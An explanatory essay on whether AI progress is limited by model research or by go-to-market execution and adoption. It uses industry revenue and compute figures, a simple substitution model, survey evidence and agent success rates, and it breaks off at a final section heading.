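# Research or go-to-market execution as the bottleneck in AI progress, and what it means for startups built on foundation models

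## Who builds models, who builds applications, and what a bottleneck is

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can support many tasks and products. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies attempt it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of these model developers. Thousands of application companies sell products that run on foundation models, mostly ones they did not train. These products include coding assistants, note-taking software, and tools for insurers or law firms.

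People in the industry disagree about what now limits progress. Some think the models are still not good enough, so research to improve them matters most. Others think the models can already do far more than anyone uses them for, and that the slow part is selling them, fitting them into organisations and getting people to rely on them. A founder who thinks research is the limit may wait for the next model and build for it, while one who thinks use is the limit will hire salespeople now. Funders of AI safety work (research, testing and safeguards meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm) face a similar choice between the few companies that train models and the many that put them to use.

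Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "progress" and "bottleneck" to mean different things, and evidence can't settle that part.

### Four layers and one payment

The industry has roughly four layers, and each sells to the one above it. The bottom layer is chips, the graphics processors (GPUs) and similar devices that do the arithmetic behind AI models. No company makes a chip from start to finish. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, traces chip production back through memory, packaging and lithography to mineral refining. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

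Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train foundation models and then to run them for customers, which is called inference. Application companies are at the top. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the companies in the upper two layers "developers" and "deployers". Its example of a deployer is Cursor, which makes a code editor and combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) adds "implementors", which may sit between the deployer and the product's users. One example is a service provider that works with businesses in a single industry. The same paper notes that foundation models cut across industries, so a supplier of hospital software and a supplier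 of banking software can both depend on the same developer.

One company can operate in several layers. Google sells whole computing systems built around its own AI chip, the TPU (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). It also rents out cloud computing, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them. In Google's *Q4 earnings call*, the chief executive describes this as a "full-stack approach"; economists call it vertical integration. When an executive talks about limits, it matters which layer they have in mind. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes the chip, networking and data-centre businesses as capital-intensive and short of supply, while models and applications face competition, slow adoption and uncertainty about how to make money. Someone who sells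 chips and someone who sells software for accountants could therefore honestly disagree about the bottleneck.

Suppose a small design firm pays for Notion, which makes software for notes and projects. According to Xu and colleagues, Notion builds one of its features, External Agents, on Anthropic's Claude models. It reaches them through an API, a paid connection that lets an outside product send requests to a developer's model. When an employee of the design firm asks an agent to turn a folder of client notes into a project plan, Notion's software collects the notes, adds instructions and sends everything to Claude, perhaps many times as the agent works through its steps.

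Those requests cost Notion money. Anthropic mostly charges businesses by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent that takes twenty steps to do a task uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that customers pay Anthropic more as they use more tokens per task. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers on consumption-based fees, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which draws on the prospectus that Anthropic published that October before selling shares to the public.

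Anthropic then pays for computing, because it runs Claude largely on machines that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies own. In the six months to June 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development of future models. The design firm's subscription, along with investors' money, therefore helps pay for the next model as well as the project plan. The cloud companies spend money on buildings, electricity and chips, the chip designers pay TSMC to manufacture and package the chips, and TSMC buys scanners from ASML.

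Money does not flow in this order. According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and must pay much of that however little its customers use. Many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Developers must decide how much computing power to secure well before they know the demand, so they can end up with too much or too little. These figures describe one company, and other developers may have agreed to different terms.

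A business can also buy Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud service. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes these services as partners in Anthropic's sales. In that case, the cloud company both supplies Anthropic and sells its model. An application company can instead use an open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. If it runs Qwen on rented machines, it pays a cloud company and need not pay Alibaba, though Alibaba also offers to host the models for a fee. How much of the customer's money each layer keeps is a separate question from the route the money takes.

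### Selling, building and adopting

Go-to-market execution is the work of turning a capability into paid use. It includes deciding what to offer, to whom and in what form, as well as sales, pricing, integration with the customer's systems, and customer training and support. It does not include product engineering or the customer's own adoption, which can fail for different reasons, although people often use the phrase for everything that happens after a model leaves the laboratory.

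Suppose an insurer buys an assistant for handling claims. Before the application company could sell it, its engineers had to build a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. They connected the model to a store of policy documents, had it cite the clause behind each decision, and tried it on a few hundred old claims. This work is product engineering, and the company can measure any improvement from it by running tests that don't require customers.

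Go-to-market execution starts with finding the insurer. Someone then has to persuade its managers, get through the security review, decide whether to charge per claim or per employee, connect the assistant to the insurer's records, and teach the claims handlers how it works. If this goes well, the result is one more customer with a system that works on its premises.

Adoption is what the insurer then does with the assistant. Its rules may require a senior handler to retype every decision, so the assistant saves no time until management changes them. The handlers may also distrust the assistant or fear for their jobs, and so not use it. The seller can advise and encourage but has no authority to reorganise the insurer's claims department, which is the practical reason for treating adoption separately. An application company can double its sales staff next year if it has the money, but if its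 customers need three years to change how they work, the extra salespeople will bring in more contracts but little more use of the product.

The boundaries are blurry, especially around integration. A vendor's engineer who spends a month at the insurer connecting databases is using engineering skills to do go-to-market work. Xu and colleagues treat both kinds of work as one costly investment in adaptation by the deployer, which covers evaluating the AI model's behaviour, integrating data and tools, and adjusting the application to its task. That is reasonable for studying how developers set prices and how open they make their models, but someone deciding whom to hire needs a finer division. A workable rule is to count work as product engineering when the next customer benefits without further effort, and as go-to-market execution when the company has to repeat it for each customer or kind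 of customer.

### Progress in what?

When people say AI is progressing, they may mean an increase in any of three different outputs: the capability of the best model, the amount people get done with AI, or the monetary value of what the industry produces.

Frontier capability is what the best existing model can do when used well. Researchers measure it, imperfectly, with tests. Deployed capability is what AI systems in actual use do for the people and firms that have them. It has to be measured in use, for example by counting how many claims an insurer's AI assistant settles in a week and how many of those it settles correctly. Economic value is the worth in money of whatever that use changes for the user, the seller and anyone else it affects. Revenue is the usual stand-in because companies publish it, but it is a poor one because it can understate or overstate the value. A customer who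 pays $20 for software that saves $500 of work gains $480 that appears in no AI company's accounts, while a customer who pays for software and never opens it adds to revenue but gains nothing.

The three can change separately. Frontier capability rises when a developer finishes a better model, even if nobody outside the company can use it. Deployed capability rises when a firm connects last year's model to its records. Heavy use can produce little value, as when two companies both use AI to write longer legal letters to each other.

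A claim about a bottleneck is incomplete unless it specifies the output being limited. Two people could name different bottlenecks without disagreeing, because they have different outputs in mind. If the output is frontier capability, "research is the bottleneck" is close to true by definition, since sales can improve the best model only by paying for research, which has limits of its own. It is almost as safe to say "go-to-market execution is the bottleneck" when the output is one application company's revenue next quarter, because that company cannot retrain the model by then but can call more customers.

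The second of those sentences also depends on which firm and period it refers to. An application company can grow by taking customers from a rival whose product is just as good. In that case selling was the company's bottleneck, but the industry as a whole gained nothing. The dispute that matters, and that remains even when people understand each other's terms, is about what limits deployed capability or economic value across the industry over some years.

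### Measuring a bottleneck

The bottleneck is the input for which a given percentage increase would raise the chosen output most. This is a better definition than the everyday one, in which the bottleneck is whatever is scarcest. The two definitions often identify the same input, but not always, and a small formula shows when they differ.

Let V be economic value, C capability and D deployment capacity, meaning everything that puts capability to use. Suppose that

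V = [0.5 C^r + 0.5 D^r]^(1/r)

Economists know this as a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The number r describes how well one input can stand in for the other. When r is strongly negative they are poor substitutes, like engines and wheels: a second engine is no help to a car with no wheels. When r is positive they are good substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. (At exactly r = 0 the formula breaks down as written, but as r approaches zero V approaches the square root of C times D, and the two inputs matter equally.)

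When C = 4 and D = 1, capability is well ahead of deployment. With r = −2, C^r is 1/16 and D^r is 1. Their average is 0.531, and raising that to the power −1/2 gives V = 1.372. Increasing capability by 10%, to C = 4.4, raises V to 1.379, while increasing deployment capacity by 10% instead raises it to 1.500. With r = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots, 2 and 1, to get 1.5, then squares the result to get V = 2.25. Here 10% more capability gives 2.399, and 10% more deployment capacity gives 2.324.

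| | Effect on V of 10% more capability | Effect on V of 10% more deployment capacity |
|---|---|---|
| r = −2 (poor substitutes) | about 0.5% | about 9.3% |
| r = 0.5 (good substitutes) | about 6.6% | about 3.3% |

C and D are the same in both rows, but the bottleneck is deployment in the upper row and capability in the lower. For small changes, the effect of capability divided by the effect of deployment capacity is (C/D)^r, which is 1/16 in the upper row and 2 in the lower. Whenever C is larger than D, the bottleneck is deployment if r is negative and capability if r is positive.

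The numbers are arbitrary and only illustrate the idea. A real estimate would be hard to make, since neither capability nor deployment capacity has natural units and it is not obvious what "10% more capability" would look like. But the example does show that a capability overhang, the gap between what existing models could do and what people use them for, does not by itself make deployment the bottleneck. In the lower row the gap is just as wide, yet adding capability still helps more than adding deployment capacity. Many people conclude from the overhang that deployment must be the bottleneck, but that conclusion also requires the premise that better models cannot make up for weak deployment.

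Whether they can is an empirical question, with plausible arguments on both sides. A hospital's systems may be closed to outside software, in which case a more capable model has no more access than a less capable one. With r = −2 and D stuck at 1, even unlimited capability would raise V only from 1.37 to 1.41. On the other hand, models might come to do part of the work of deployment. If a model can read badly organised records, work out which system holds which data and show new users how to use it, the people who sell it have less integration and user training to do. If models improve in that direction, r rises, and the answer could change within a few years.

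The definition leaves out cost, so an investor who correctly identifies the bottleneck still can't tell from that alone where to spend next. Suppose r = 0.5, and adding 10% to capability costs three times as much as adding 10% to deployment capacity. Capability is still the bottleneck, with a gain of 6.6% against 3.3% for deployment. But the money that buys the 3.3% gain from deployment would buy only about 2.2% from capability, if a third of the money buys about a third of the gain.

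The formula also ignores the link between growth in C and growth in D. Revenue from deployment pays for research, as the design firm's payment showed, and the seller learns from use. Xu and colleagues model this learning over two periods. They hold the base model's quality fixed and let the deployer learn from running it, so adapting the same family of models costs less the second time. In the terms used here, D rises because it was already in use, while C stays the same. Some of that know-how may not carry over if the deployer switches to a different developer's model.

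D also combines several factors, which can include product engineering, go-to-market execution, customer adoption and the chips needed to serve requests. Showing that D is the bottleneck therefore doesn't show that sales and integration are. The hard cases below are mostly hard for this reason.

### Four hard cases

Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, then its most powerful model, because of its offensive cyber capabilities. Finishing the model raised frontier capability, although outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's word for that. Deployed capability hardly changed, apart from any use Anthropic made of the model itself (and the company was investigating reports that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access). It would be odd to call either research or sales the bottleneck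 on wider use, because the research had succeeded and more of either would have added nothing while Anthropic judged release too dangerous.

Better safeguards would have helped, as would some way of deciding who could safely have the model. Later models in the line reached customers in roughly this way. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced one underlying model in two forms. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only by application, to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research. A withheld model technically adds to the overhang, but go-to-market execution cannot close that part of it.

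The harness raises a different difficulty. In a hypothetical coding test, a model might complete 40 of 100 tasks, then 55 after an application company gives it a better way to plan and check its work. This kind of improvement is familiar. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, tells customers that a mode in which the assistant plans before it acts improves both efficiency and task success. The extra 15 tasks could be counted as a gain from deployment, since nobody has retrained the model. Xu and colleagues in effect classify them this way, because they count instructions, document retrieval and tool-using agents as adaptation of a fixed model.

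Yet frontier capability is what the best model can do when well used, and the better harness is a better way to use it. If the model was the best available and nobody had scored 55 with it before, then product engineers at an application company raised observable frontier capability. Deployed capability rises later, once customers have the new harness. The engineers' work was neither research nor selling, so a choice between those two leaves it out, but the definition of a bottleneck covers it if engineering counts as a separate input. A rising test score is therefore weak evidence for the importance of model research unless the harness stayed the same between the two tests.

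Unused licences appear to be the clearest example of a deployment problem. If a firm buys AI software for 5,000 employees and only 400 open it, the seller's revenue goes up, but deployed capability increases only as far as people use the software. In early 2026, on its fourth-quarter results call, Google said that it had sold more than eight million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise within four months of launch. This is evidence of successful selling but not of use, since a seat counts as sold whether or not anyone uses it.

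Low use can have several causes, and sales figures don't show which one is responsible. Perhaps nobody trained the staff, in which case go-to-market execution stopped too early, when the customer paid rather than when employees were using the product. Perhaps managers never changed the procedures that the software was supposed to replace, and the bottleneck is adoption. Or perhaps employees tried the software in the first week, found that it got their work wrong, and sensibly gave up, in which case a more capable model would help more than any amount of training. The way to find out is to give one department only a better model and another only better training, and see where use rises.

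Surveys of disappointed buyers have the same weakness. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that after they had invested in AI "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This is evidence against treating AI revenue as a measure of economic value. But a company can be disappointed because its staff ignored the tools or because they used them so much that the bill exceeded the savings, and the backlash Axios describes is about cost. Consumption-based fees help a little because a customer who sends no requests mostly pays nothing, so revenue follows use more closely than it does when developers sell seats. That revenue still depends on tokens rather than results, so an agent that takes forty steps to do a ten-step job raises the developer's revenue.

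Finally, a seller may have too few chips to serve customers who are willing to pay. On 29 April 2026 Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, told analysts that the company was "compute constrained in the near term" and that cloud revenue would otherwise have been higher, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In July the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that supply was still short, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company planned to use other firms' computing capacity in the third quarter while it built more of its own. Executives have reasons to say this, since it makes the product look good and helps to justify heavy spending on data centres. The plan to use outside capacity is better evidence than the remark, because a company with idle machines would have little reason to use other firms'. Google Cloud still grew despite the shortage, with sales in that third quarter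 up 103% on the year before, according to Haranas.

Suppose that a provider can serve 80 of every 100 requests that customers want to send. With 10% more chips, it serves 88. If more selling raises demand by 10% instead, it still serves 80, and unmet requests grow from 20 to 30. If output is measured by requests served, the bottleneck is therefore computing capacity, not selling or how clever the model is. Research that cuts the computing needed for each answer helps in the same way as buying chips. If output is measured by economic value, a better model could also help by making each of the 80 answers worth more. If it is measured by revenue, the provider could also raise its prices, which is go-to-market work.

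GitHub ran into several of these at once. On 20 April 2026 (The Next Web, *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups*), it stopped taking new customers for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans and tightened the limits on existing ones. Customers had begun to run agents for long stretches, often several at a time, which used far more computing power than the plans allowed for. GitHub said this had strained its infrastructure, but it also blamed its pricing structure, because a handful of requests could now cost more than a customer paid for the whole month. More chips would have let it serve more customers, but at a loss. GitHub began gradually letting new customers in again on 17 June. Its notice, *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026), announced easier upgrades to more expensive plans and a way for customers to pay for extra use once their allowance ran out, but did not mention any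 new computing capacity.

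## The case that go-to-market execution is the bottleneck

People who think AI progress now depends more on getting models used than on improving them tend to rely on four claims:

1. Existing models can already do a great deal of valuable work.
2. Most organisations use them for only a small part of that work.
3. The cause is poor integration, missing skills and unchanged ways of working, not the quality of the models.
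4. Effort spent on deployment therefore yields more than the same effort spent on better models.

The fourth claim holds only if the first three are true, better models can't make up for weak deployment, and suppliers can speed up a slow office by spending more on it.

### Who makes the case

OpenAI has made this case very publicly. In *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026), it urged the world to make tracking the capability overhang a key focus. Two executives who ran commercial parts of the company took up the argument. Fidji Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, told staff that "raw intelligence won't be enough" and that OpenAI had to turn it into usefulness through better products. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads the OpenAI for Countries programme, applied the idea to nations. Microsoft made a similar argument,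 according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*.

All of these proponents sell the thing they think people underuse. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns that countries risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse, then announces an expansion of the programme Osborne runs, with offers to governments in education, health and cybersecurity. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, and OpenAI also has a commercial interest in better models. The Decoder reported that the company was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month, and added that it would need much better agents to justify those prices. That September, OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which suggests it doesn't think its current models are good enough.

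The interest matters more for how OpenAI measures the overhang. Its main statistic is that the typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. Osborne adds that, among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some use three times as much of this "thinking" capability per person as others. Income does not fully explain the difference, since Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the top users of agentic tools. But these figures compare users with each other, while OpenAI defines the overhang as the gap between what a model could do and what people get from it. If every user became a power user, the first ratio would fall to one without showing how much of the models' potential was still unused. Computing power is also an input, and a long, muddled session can use a lot of it without producing much.

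A sevenfold difference among ChatGPT's users could exist even if nobody lacked training or access, since usage also varies widely within OpenAI. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at the company's list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is nearly a tenfold difference among people at the company that makes the agents, although the two ratios don't measure quite the same thing.

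### What models can already do

The claim that models can do a lot of valuable work is much better supported than the sevenfold statistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

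Capability is also growing faster than OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimated. The report put the doubling time for task length at roughly seven months, but Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months. Task length would grow a little over threefold in a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second. Few companies could change their procedures at either pace, so the overhang would probably widen even if adoption went well.

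However, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours still fails at half of the 27-hour tasks it tries. This may be tolerable for a programmer who can run the result and see whether it works, but less so for someone who has to sign a tax return. METR also chose tasks with answers that people can check, which makes for good measurement but leaves out much office work. So the evidence for the first claim is strong for software and similar work, but weaker for other work.

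### How much organisations use

The most quoted figure for low use comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. "We are so early," the technology analyst Ben Bajarin wrote in response, pointing out that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software.

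Total expenses are an odd thing to compare AI spending with, because they include costs such as a refiner's crude oil and a supermarket's groceries. A company with expenses of $30 billion a year could pay Anthropic $29 million and still come in under 0.1%. The figure also leaves out any spending on OpenAI and Google. Spending is also a poor guide to how much a company uses AI, because prices change. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim in the prospectus that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that moved all its work from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and changed nothing else would get the same work done, while the share of its expenses going to Anthropic would fall by about 40%.

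According to the same document, Claude Enterprise users who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher uses that much computing in about fifteen minutes of an eight-hour day. We wouldn't expect an accountant to need as much computing as an AI researcher, but most of these users evidently do little with the product. Their employers have already bought it, so something other than a lack of sales outreach is holding them back.

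Timing may explain part of the gap in adoption between coders and other office workers. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, as a preview in February 2025, but did not release Claude Cowork, the equivalent for general office work, until January 2026. The company says Cowork's adoption has outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. If that continues, some of the gap will turn out to have come from the lack of a suitable product, which is a problem of product engineering.

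Some of the best evidence on firms in general comes from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. They asked firms identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026 (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers replied, from samples stratified to represent firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers in *Firm Data on AI* and call them the first representative international data on firms' use of AI.

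About 70% of firms said they use AI, and younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed use it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity over the previous three years.

If 70% of firms use AI and 80% have seen no effect on productivity, then at least half of all firms both use it and have seen no effect. The usual adoption figure counts any firm that uses AI at all, even if an executive only asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, so it includes many firms that have detected no change from using it.

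The survey's three-year window runs from around the end of 2022 to January 2026. For most of that time, models were far weaker than today's, so the "no effect" finding partly reflects products that customers no longer buy. Like Bain's survey, it also doesn't show whether the tools or the firms were at fault, and the deployment argument holds only if it was mostly the firms.

A better-known figure rests on weaker evidence. In 2025 NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The GenAI Divide*, which reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their investment in generative AI. Its researchers interviewed managers, handed out questionnaires at industry conferences and read public announcements of AI projects. Critics objected that this sample was not representative. They also objected to the definition of success, which required a measurable financial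 effect soon after the pilot. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week would count as a failure if the saving did not show up in the accounts. The study attributed much of the problem to tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to the way a company worked, though people often cite it as proof that companies are bad at deployment. Those faults lie partly in the harness and perhaps partly in the model, so it is not obvious that more salespeople could fix them.

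### Why reorganising takes so long

The third claim, that the obstacle lies in organisations, gets its best support from history. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity did not come until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. Owners placed the machines to suit the shafts, often on several floors to keep the shafts short. Many of the first owners to try electricity saved some coal by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor, but they kept the shafts, the belts and the building.

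The larger gain came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping a whole floor. But that required a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money. The technology was good enough decades before the buildings and habits around it had changed. An insurer whose senior handlers retype every decision made by an AI assistant has similarly adopted a new technology without reorganizing the work around it.

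*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes how this appears in economic statistics. Reorganising is an investment, but accountants mostly record it as a cost. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a month, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign how the firm works. Output drops to 90 units a month, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm is building something valuable that the figures leave out. When the ten go back to production, the firm makes 115 units a month. Productivity seems to jump, but part of the extra output is the return on the redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

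The executives' answers could reflect the bottom of the J-curve, as the deployment argument implies, or a technology that will never pay off, since the two look much the same in the early years. But a firm in the dip should see its productivity fall, and should be able to name the people it has taken off other work. Most executives reported no effect at all, and the average one uses AI for 1.5 hours a week, which suggests that most of these firms had not started to reorganise around AI by the end of 2025.

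The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat progress in AI methods, the building of applications, and adoption by people and firms as separate steps. Methods can advance in months, but adoption depends on how quickly people learn, organisations change and regulators are satisfied, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a leap in model capability does not produce a similar leap in the economy, because the slower steps still have to happen.

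If they are right, claim 3 is well supported and claim 4 is somewhat weakened. Factory owners waited forty years for their old buildings to wear out and for engineers and managers to learn a new way of designing factories, not because the makers of electric motors had too few salesmen. History of this kind suggests that adoption is the bottleneck, but it gives much less reason to think that a supplier can speed adoption up by spending more on go-to-market execution.

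### Engineers on the customer's premises

AI companies can help with the customer's side of the work by sending forward-deployed engineers, and in 2026 they put a good deal of effort into doing so. These engineers work inside a customer's organisation, sometimes for months. The software company Palantir made the job well known. At the insurer, such an engineer would sit with the claims handlers and watch what they do, which often differs from the manual. The engineer would find out which of three databases holds the current version of a policy, get permission to connect the model to it, build tests from old claims, and adjust the harness until the handlers had no more complaints. The engineer might also tell the head of claims that the retyping rule makes the project pointless.

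A salesperson can't usually have that last conversation, because salespeople lack both the technical standing and the weeks of observation. The engineer has no authority to change the rule either, but is talking to someone who does. Meanwhile, the supplier learns what to build for its next customer. If the work goes well, some of what began as go-to-market execution at one insurer becomes product engineering for all insurers. If it goes badly, the supplier becomes a consultancy, doing as much work for its fiftieth customer as for its first.

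OpenAI and Anthropic both set up businesses in 2026 to do this kind of deployment work, and OpenAI bought the consultancy Tomoro. These decisions are better evidence than any essay about the overhang, because they cost money and depart from how model developers earn it. According to Fried, Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million as of the end of the third quarter, only a little below that of the chip designer Nvidia. A developer reaches such a figure by selling tokens, which takes few extra staff as volume grows, whereas sending engineers to insurance companies lowers the average. A company would do that only if it expected each engineer to generate a lot of paid use that wouldn't otherwise happen, or if it feared that someone else would do it first.

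The second motive weakens the inference. A developer that sends its own engineers to a large customer may win business that an application company would have had, without necessarily adding much to the total amount of useful AI work. Developers also invest in deployment and research at the same time, so their behaviour does not show a simple preference for one over the other.

Distribution, in the narrower sense of getting the product onto a customer's list of approved suppliers, looks like less of an obstacle than it once was. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many companies already have accounts and contracts. Half the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, so it already sells to a large share, perhaps most, of the very largest firms it might want as customers. Most of the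 remaining work comes after the contract is signed.

### Unreliable models as a rival explanation

Many people who use little AI may have tried it and sensibly given up because it got their work wrong. If so, low use is a research problem, and the second claim counts against the first.

OpenAI is a good place to test this because little there stands in the way of adoption. Its researchers understand the models, work mostly in code, have no outside vendor to vet and can ask the people who built the agents for help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, gives data on their work. In October, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. EconoTimes reported that between August and mid-October,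 agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models.

So even here, agents failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Training courses and better procurement would not have changed that much. The researchers who spoke to OpenAI complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answers "No", based on early results from a separate test, InnovationEval.

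These rates don't carry over directly to other offices. AI research is difficult, and the researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they picked ambitious ones, the agents would do better on routine claims, but if they picked tasks they expected to succeed, the true rate across all their work would be lower. The method is also uncertain. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that an AI agent had classified whether each task succeeded, and that it counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. It also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures use an updated method and cover success without human intervention.

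More surprisingly, the researchers rely heavily on agents that often fail. They averaged 5.7 agent workdays for every day of their own, and more than two thirds ran at least four agents at once at their average daily peak. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents. Unreliability alone therefore probably doesn't explain why other people use agents so little.

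A small calculation suggests why both things can be true. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours. An agent tries it first, and the person then spends c hours checking the result. If the agent has failed, which happens with probability 1 − p, the person does the task from scratch. On average the task now takes c + 3(1 − p) hours in place of 3, so the saving is

3 − [c + 3(1 − p)] = 3p − c

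The table uses OpenAI's three success rates for p. (Only the 46% comes from tasks of about this length, so the other two rows are illustrations.)

| Agent's success rate | Half an hour to check | One hour to check | Two hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | saves 0.25 hours | loses 0.25 | loses 1.25 |
| 46% | saves 0.88 | saves 0.38 | loses 0.62 |
| 79% | saves 1.87 | saves 1.37 | saves 0.37 |

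An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is well worth using for someone who can check its work in half an hour, but a waste of time for someone who needs two hours. A programmer often has automatic tests that do most of the checking, while a claims handler may have to reread the whole file. The same model, with the same error rate, can therefore be worth thousands of dollars a day to one person and nothing to another.

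The table also shows that research and deployment offer alternative ways to solve the same problem. If the model succeeds 46% of the time and each check takes two hours, halving the checking time helps the handler about as much as raising the success rate to 79%. Product engineering could shorten the check by having the assistant cite the clause behind each decision, and research could shorten it by producing a model that reliably flags its own doubtful answers.

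The calculation so far assumes that the person catches every failure. If one failure in ten slips through and takes 20 hours to fix, then with a half-hour check and 46% success, the saving falls from 0.88 hours to almost zero. With 79% success, the agent still saves about an hour and a half. Where undetected errors are serious, as in medicine, law or a bank's accounts, better models therefore become much more important relative to better deployment. Rijo notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists wrong answers among its risks, along with changing usage limits and the retirement of older models that customers have built their work around. A customer might reasonably hold back for any of these reasons, but only wrong answers are mainly a research problem.

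Cost also limits how much customers use AI, separately from reliability and the customer's organisation. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", Axios reported. Unlike researchers at a model developer, an insurer pays list prices out of a departmental budget, and a cheaper model of the same quality might raise its use more than a forward-deployed engineer would.

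The change over time at OpenAI points to research as the bottleneck, though not decisively. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, at a company where adoption was never the main difficulty. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Better models are the natural explanation for such fast changes, but OpenAI cautions that its researchers also changed what they delegated, and that its figures don't isolate the models' capability. Learning what to delegate is a form of adoption. It also seems to have happened quickly, which suggests that the forty years it took to adopt the electric motor are a poor forecast for work that is mostly text and code.

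### Capability, use and value

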